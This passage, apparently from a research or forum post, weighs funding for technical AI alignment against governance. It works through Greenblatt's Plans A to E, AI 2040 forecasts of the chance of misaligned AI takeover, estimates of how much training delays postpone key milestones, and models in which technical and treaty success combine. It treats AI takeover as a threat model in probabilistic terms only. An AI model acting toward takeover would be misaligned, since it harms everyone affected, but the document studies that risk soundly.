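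Calling funding a "bet" may encourage funders to favour the work most likely to succeed. A gambler who backs the favourite gets paid if it wins, even though the bet didn't help it win, but a funder who backs technical alignment gains nothing extra if it would have succeeded anyway. MIRI avoided this mistake when it moved from research to policy, because it thought both were very unlikely to succeed and asked which was less hopeless.

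A funder can also support both. Suppose each doubling of the technical workforce adds two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and each doubling of the governance workforce adds one. The best split is then two technical workers for each governance worker. The forum count from September 2025 had about 600 technical workers and 500 in areas such as policy, so with these invented gains the ideal would be about 730 in technical work and 370 in governance. New money should go to technical work until the ratio reaches two to one, and after that to both.

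### Reaching a better plan, or doing better within one

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in the political will to address the risk. Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and safety work gets about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from its leadership. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

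A guaranteed move from Plan E to Plan A would be worth that full gap of 68 percentage points. A campaign that raised the chance of such a move by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 0.068 points. Greenblatt thought that effort should mainly go into Plans C and D rather than Plan A. Under Plans C and D, a great deal depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Under Plan E, he thought the focus should be on raising political will.

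To see why someone might conclude this, we can split the overall chance of success by plan:

chance of success = sum over all plans of (chance of the plan × chance of success under it)

Extra work can make a better plan more likely, or it can improve the chance of success under a plan the world may end up with anyway. Comparing the two requires estimates of how likely the world is to end up with each plan and how likely that plan is to succeed. Greenblatt and five co-authors published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. It comes with estimates for a similar set of plans, which the table gives as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The success figures are Eli Lifland's, one of the co-authors, and assume that the US attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

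| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
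| D: race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. He is more pessimistic than Greenblatt was in 2025. He puts the risk of takeover under Plan A at 28%, four times Greenblatt's estimate, and his 75% for Plan D matches what Greenblatt gave for almost no effort.

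If we take the middle of each range in the last column, Plan A has a 9% chance of happening, Plan C 15% and Plan D 37.5%. These are the effects of some small changes on the overall chance of avoiding takeover:

| Change | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| One point of probability moves from Plan D to Plan A | 0.47 points |
| One point of probability moves from Plan D to Plan C | 0.15 points |
| Success under Plan D becomes one point more likely | 0.38 points |
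| Success under Plan C becomes one point more likely | 0.15 points |
| Success under Plan A becomes one point more likely | 0.09 points |

Research that helps equally under Plans C and D raises the overall chance of success by 0.53 percentage points for each point it adds under those plans, because the world has a 53% chance of ending up with one of them. To do as much good as research for Plan D, research that helps only under Plan A has to improve the odds there by about four times as much. This fits Greenblatt's advice. But a campaign that moves one point of probability from D to A does as much good as research that adds 1.25 points to success under D, and the table can't show which would take fewer resources.

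Greenblatt's advice is not a version of the surer-bet argument either, because moving from Plan D to Plan C means persuading a company's leaders to give up some of their lead, which is governance even if no government is involved.

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A to US policymakers. A president can propose a deal to China, which a researcher at an AI company can't do. The same estimates can therefore support Plan A as national policy and Plans C and D as the best place for most individuals to work, so the recommendation isn't necessarily a change of mind.

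### What a six-week delay buys

Governance often works by delaying AI development, so forecasters can sometimes estimate its effect in days. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

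Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic continued its other research.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. All the figures assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

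| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

According to Gould and Bostock, the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They pointed out that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide "an extra year or two". Their figure is 126 days, about a third of a year.

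To compare a delay with research, we need to convert days into a change in the chance of success. In *AI 2040*, AI takes about six years to go from automating programming to being capable of takeover under Plan A, and about one year under Plan D. If the extra five years accounted for Plan A's entire 47-point gain in the chance of success, each day would add 0.026 points on average, and two to three days would add 0.05 to 0.08. Paul Christiano estimates that one researcher-year has a one in 400,000 chance of making the difference, so a delay of two to three days would be equivalent to 200 to 300 researcher-years.

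This conversion probably overstates the value of the delay, because Plan A also makes AI research public and lets outsiders check it. Extra time can't be the only thing that matters. Plan C takes only about a tenth of a year longer than Plan D, yet Lifland thinks it is 15 percentage points more likely to avoid takeover, presumably because the company does much more safety work in that time. A delay of a few days may still be worthwhile, depending on what Anthropic gives up for it and whether competitors slow down too.

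The figure of two to three days also leaves out Anthropic's main reason for the delay, to improve its security and the alignment of the next model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If the six-week delay improves alignment, most of the benefit may come from technical work that a governance decision made possible.

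### When success requires both

The first example assumed that a technical solution and a treaty were separate successes of equal value, but the value of each may depend on the other. A method for aligning AI might be useless unless a treaty makes every developer use it, and a treaty requiring safe AI might be useless if nobody knows how to build it. If both are needed and their chances are independent, the chance of a good outcome is T × G, where T is the chance of technical success and G is the chance of governance success. Adding one percentage point to T then adds G points to the chance of a good outcome, and adding one point to G adds T points.

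Alternatively, success in either technical work or governance might be enough. Governments could make a technical solution unnecessary by halting AI development for good, and no halt would be needed if every company willingly adopted a technical solution. The next table shows how much this matters when T is 70% and G is 10%.

| What a good outcome requires | Technical gain of 0.1 | Treaty gain of 0.3 | Technical gain of 0.3 | Treaty gain of 0.1 |
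|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further: each success has its own equal value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both successes | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Either success | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

When a good outcome requires both technical alignment and the treaty, the treaty is the better choice even if the same money would raise the chance of technical success three times as much. The high chance of technical success is then a reason to fund governance, although the surer-bet argument treats it as a reason to fund technical work.

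Forethought analysed this kind of dependence for survival and flourishing, which also multiply. Let T be the chance of a technical solution and G the chance of a treaty. If the same money would add the same small amount, a, to the log-odds of either one, it would raise the overall chance of success by a × T × (1 − T) × G if spent on technical work and by a × G × (1 − G) × T if spent on governance. The governance gain divided by the technical gain is (1 − G) ÷ (1 − T), so under this assumption it is always better to work on whichever is less likely to succeed. If T is 70% and G is 10%, governance is three times as good. But nobody has shown that money moves the log-odds of a treaty as easily as those of a technical solution. If it moves the treaty's log-odds less than a third as much, technical work is the better choice.

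In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, with Shlegeris, Greenblatt gave figures that fit this model. He put the chance of a misaligned takeover at 35% and the chance of any catastrophe, including authoritarian takeovers and other power grabs, at 50%. That gives a 65% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and, if AI does not take over, a 77% chance of avoiding the other catastrophes. Raising the first chance by one percentage point raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.77 points, and raising the second by one point raises it by 0.65. On these figures, the choice between technical work and governance depends almost entirely on which of the two chances is easier to raise.

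The choice also depends on how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Greenblatt guessed that even a broadly democratic future might achieve only 10 or 20% of the possible value. He compared a project that lowers takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points with one that makes a future without takeover 5% better, and thought the second could easily be better. Given his 65% chance of no takeover, the second project is about 32 times as valuable if a future with a takeover has no value. He also noted that things would look very different if everyone chose this way, and that doing so might be less cooperative.

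Governance can improve both the chance of avoiding takeover and the chance that a world which avoids takeover goes on to a great future. Lifland puts the chance of a great future at 10% under Plan D and 42% under Plan A. If only the chance of avoiding takeover changed, the chance of a great future would rise to 29%. The other 13 points come from his belief that a world which avoids takeover is more likely to go on to a great future under Plan A.

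When the values of two successes multiply, Forethought's rule of thumb is to work on each as if you were optimistic about the other. A technical researcher would therefore prefer projects that would help if governance succeeds, because a technical solution is most useful then. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D can be reconciled with this rule because his plans can succeed without good governance. Lifland gives even the race under Plan D a 25% chance of avoiding takeover, and research could raise that. If Plan D were hopeless whatever researchers did, they should ignore it and prepare for better plans, however unlikely those were.

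### When difficulty and payoff go together

These calculations all use one figure for how far spending moves each outcome and another for how much the outcome is worth. Moorhouse's example of a box, which holds either a valuable puzzle that almost nobody can solve or a puzzle worth little that almost anybody can, showed that multiplying two averages can give the wrong answer. The same problem might arise with a treaty, because a treaty is worth most when alignment is hard, and the difficulty of alignment may also affect how easy a treaty is to get.

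Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, a treaty raises the chance of success from 95% to 99%. If it is hard, a treaty raises it from 10% to 60%. A campaign would raise the chance of getting a treaty by 0.3 percentage points on average. Multiplying that by the average benefit of 27 points gives 0.08 points, slightly less than the 0.1 points that the same money would add through technical work.

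Now suppose that frightening accidents happen when alignment is hard, and that they make politicians listen. The campaign then adds 0.5 points to the chance of a treaty if alignment is hard and 0.1 points if it is easy. Its true value is 0.13 points, which is higher than that of technical work.

The correlation could also run the other way. Perhaps alignment is easy if AI systems fail visibly, so that developers can fix the faults and voters can read about them, and hard if the systems hide their faults until it is too late. The campaign would then add 0.5 points in the easy case and 0.1 in the hard one, and its true value would be 0.035 points. The averages are the same in both versions, but the campaign's value differs by a factor of more than three. Someone choosing between a treaty campaign and research should therefore estimate the effect of each in easy and hard worlds separately before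 averaging.

### Whether a precise p(doom) helps

A forum writer has argued that none of this requires a precise p(doom). The writer said that AI is the largest existential risk if its risk is above 1%, and that where the figure falls between 1% and 99% makes little difference to anyone's priorities. The writer challenged readers to name a project they would fund if p(doom) were 90–99% but not if it were 1–10%, or the reverse.

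The prioritisation specialist who thought credible figures would help governments and companies disagreed, and would rather have such figures than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. They argued that the level of risk can decide whether an action is good or bad. Suppose a country is considering a race to build advanced AI first. Racing makes a hostile government ten percentage points less likely to win, such a win is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, and the rush makes an accidental catastrophe a fifth more likely. The benefit equals a five-point cut in catastrophe risk. If the accident risk was 5%, racing adds one point and is worth it. If it was 50%, racing adds ten points and does twice as much harm as good. The answer changes at 25%, so the country needs to know roughly where the risk lies between 1% and 99%.

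The same specialist quoted Holden Karnofsky, who thought that good evidence about the difficulty of alignment would redirect a lot of money. If alignment is very hard, funders could concentrate on persuading people of that and pushing for coordination. If it isn't, they could help the countries and companies most likely to make wise decisions get ahead.

In reply, the writer agreed that it would be more useful to know how much a project can change p(doom), but knew of no work that estimated this directly. Another reader thought that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably didn't matter, though people don't agree even on the order of magnitude.

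The model in which success requires both a technical solution (with probability T) and a treaty (with probability G) supports part of each side's case. Suppose G is 10% and the money would add either 0.3 points to T or 0.1 points to G. Technical work is the better choice if T is below 30%, and the treaty is better if T is above 30%. Someone unsure whether T is 50% or 70% would choose the treaty either way, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change their decision, but it could for someone unsure whether T is 20% or 40%. A more precise estimate of p(doom) alone wouldn't settle the choice, because the same p(doom) can favor either option. It is 93% both when T is 70% and G is 10% and when T is 10% and G is 70%, but the treaty is more than twice as good a use of the money in the first case, and technical work is 21 times as good in the second.
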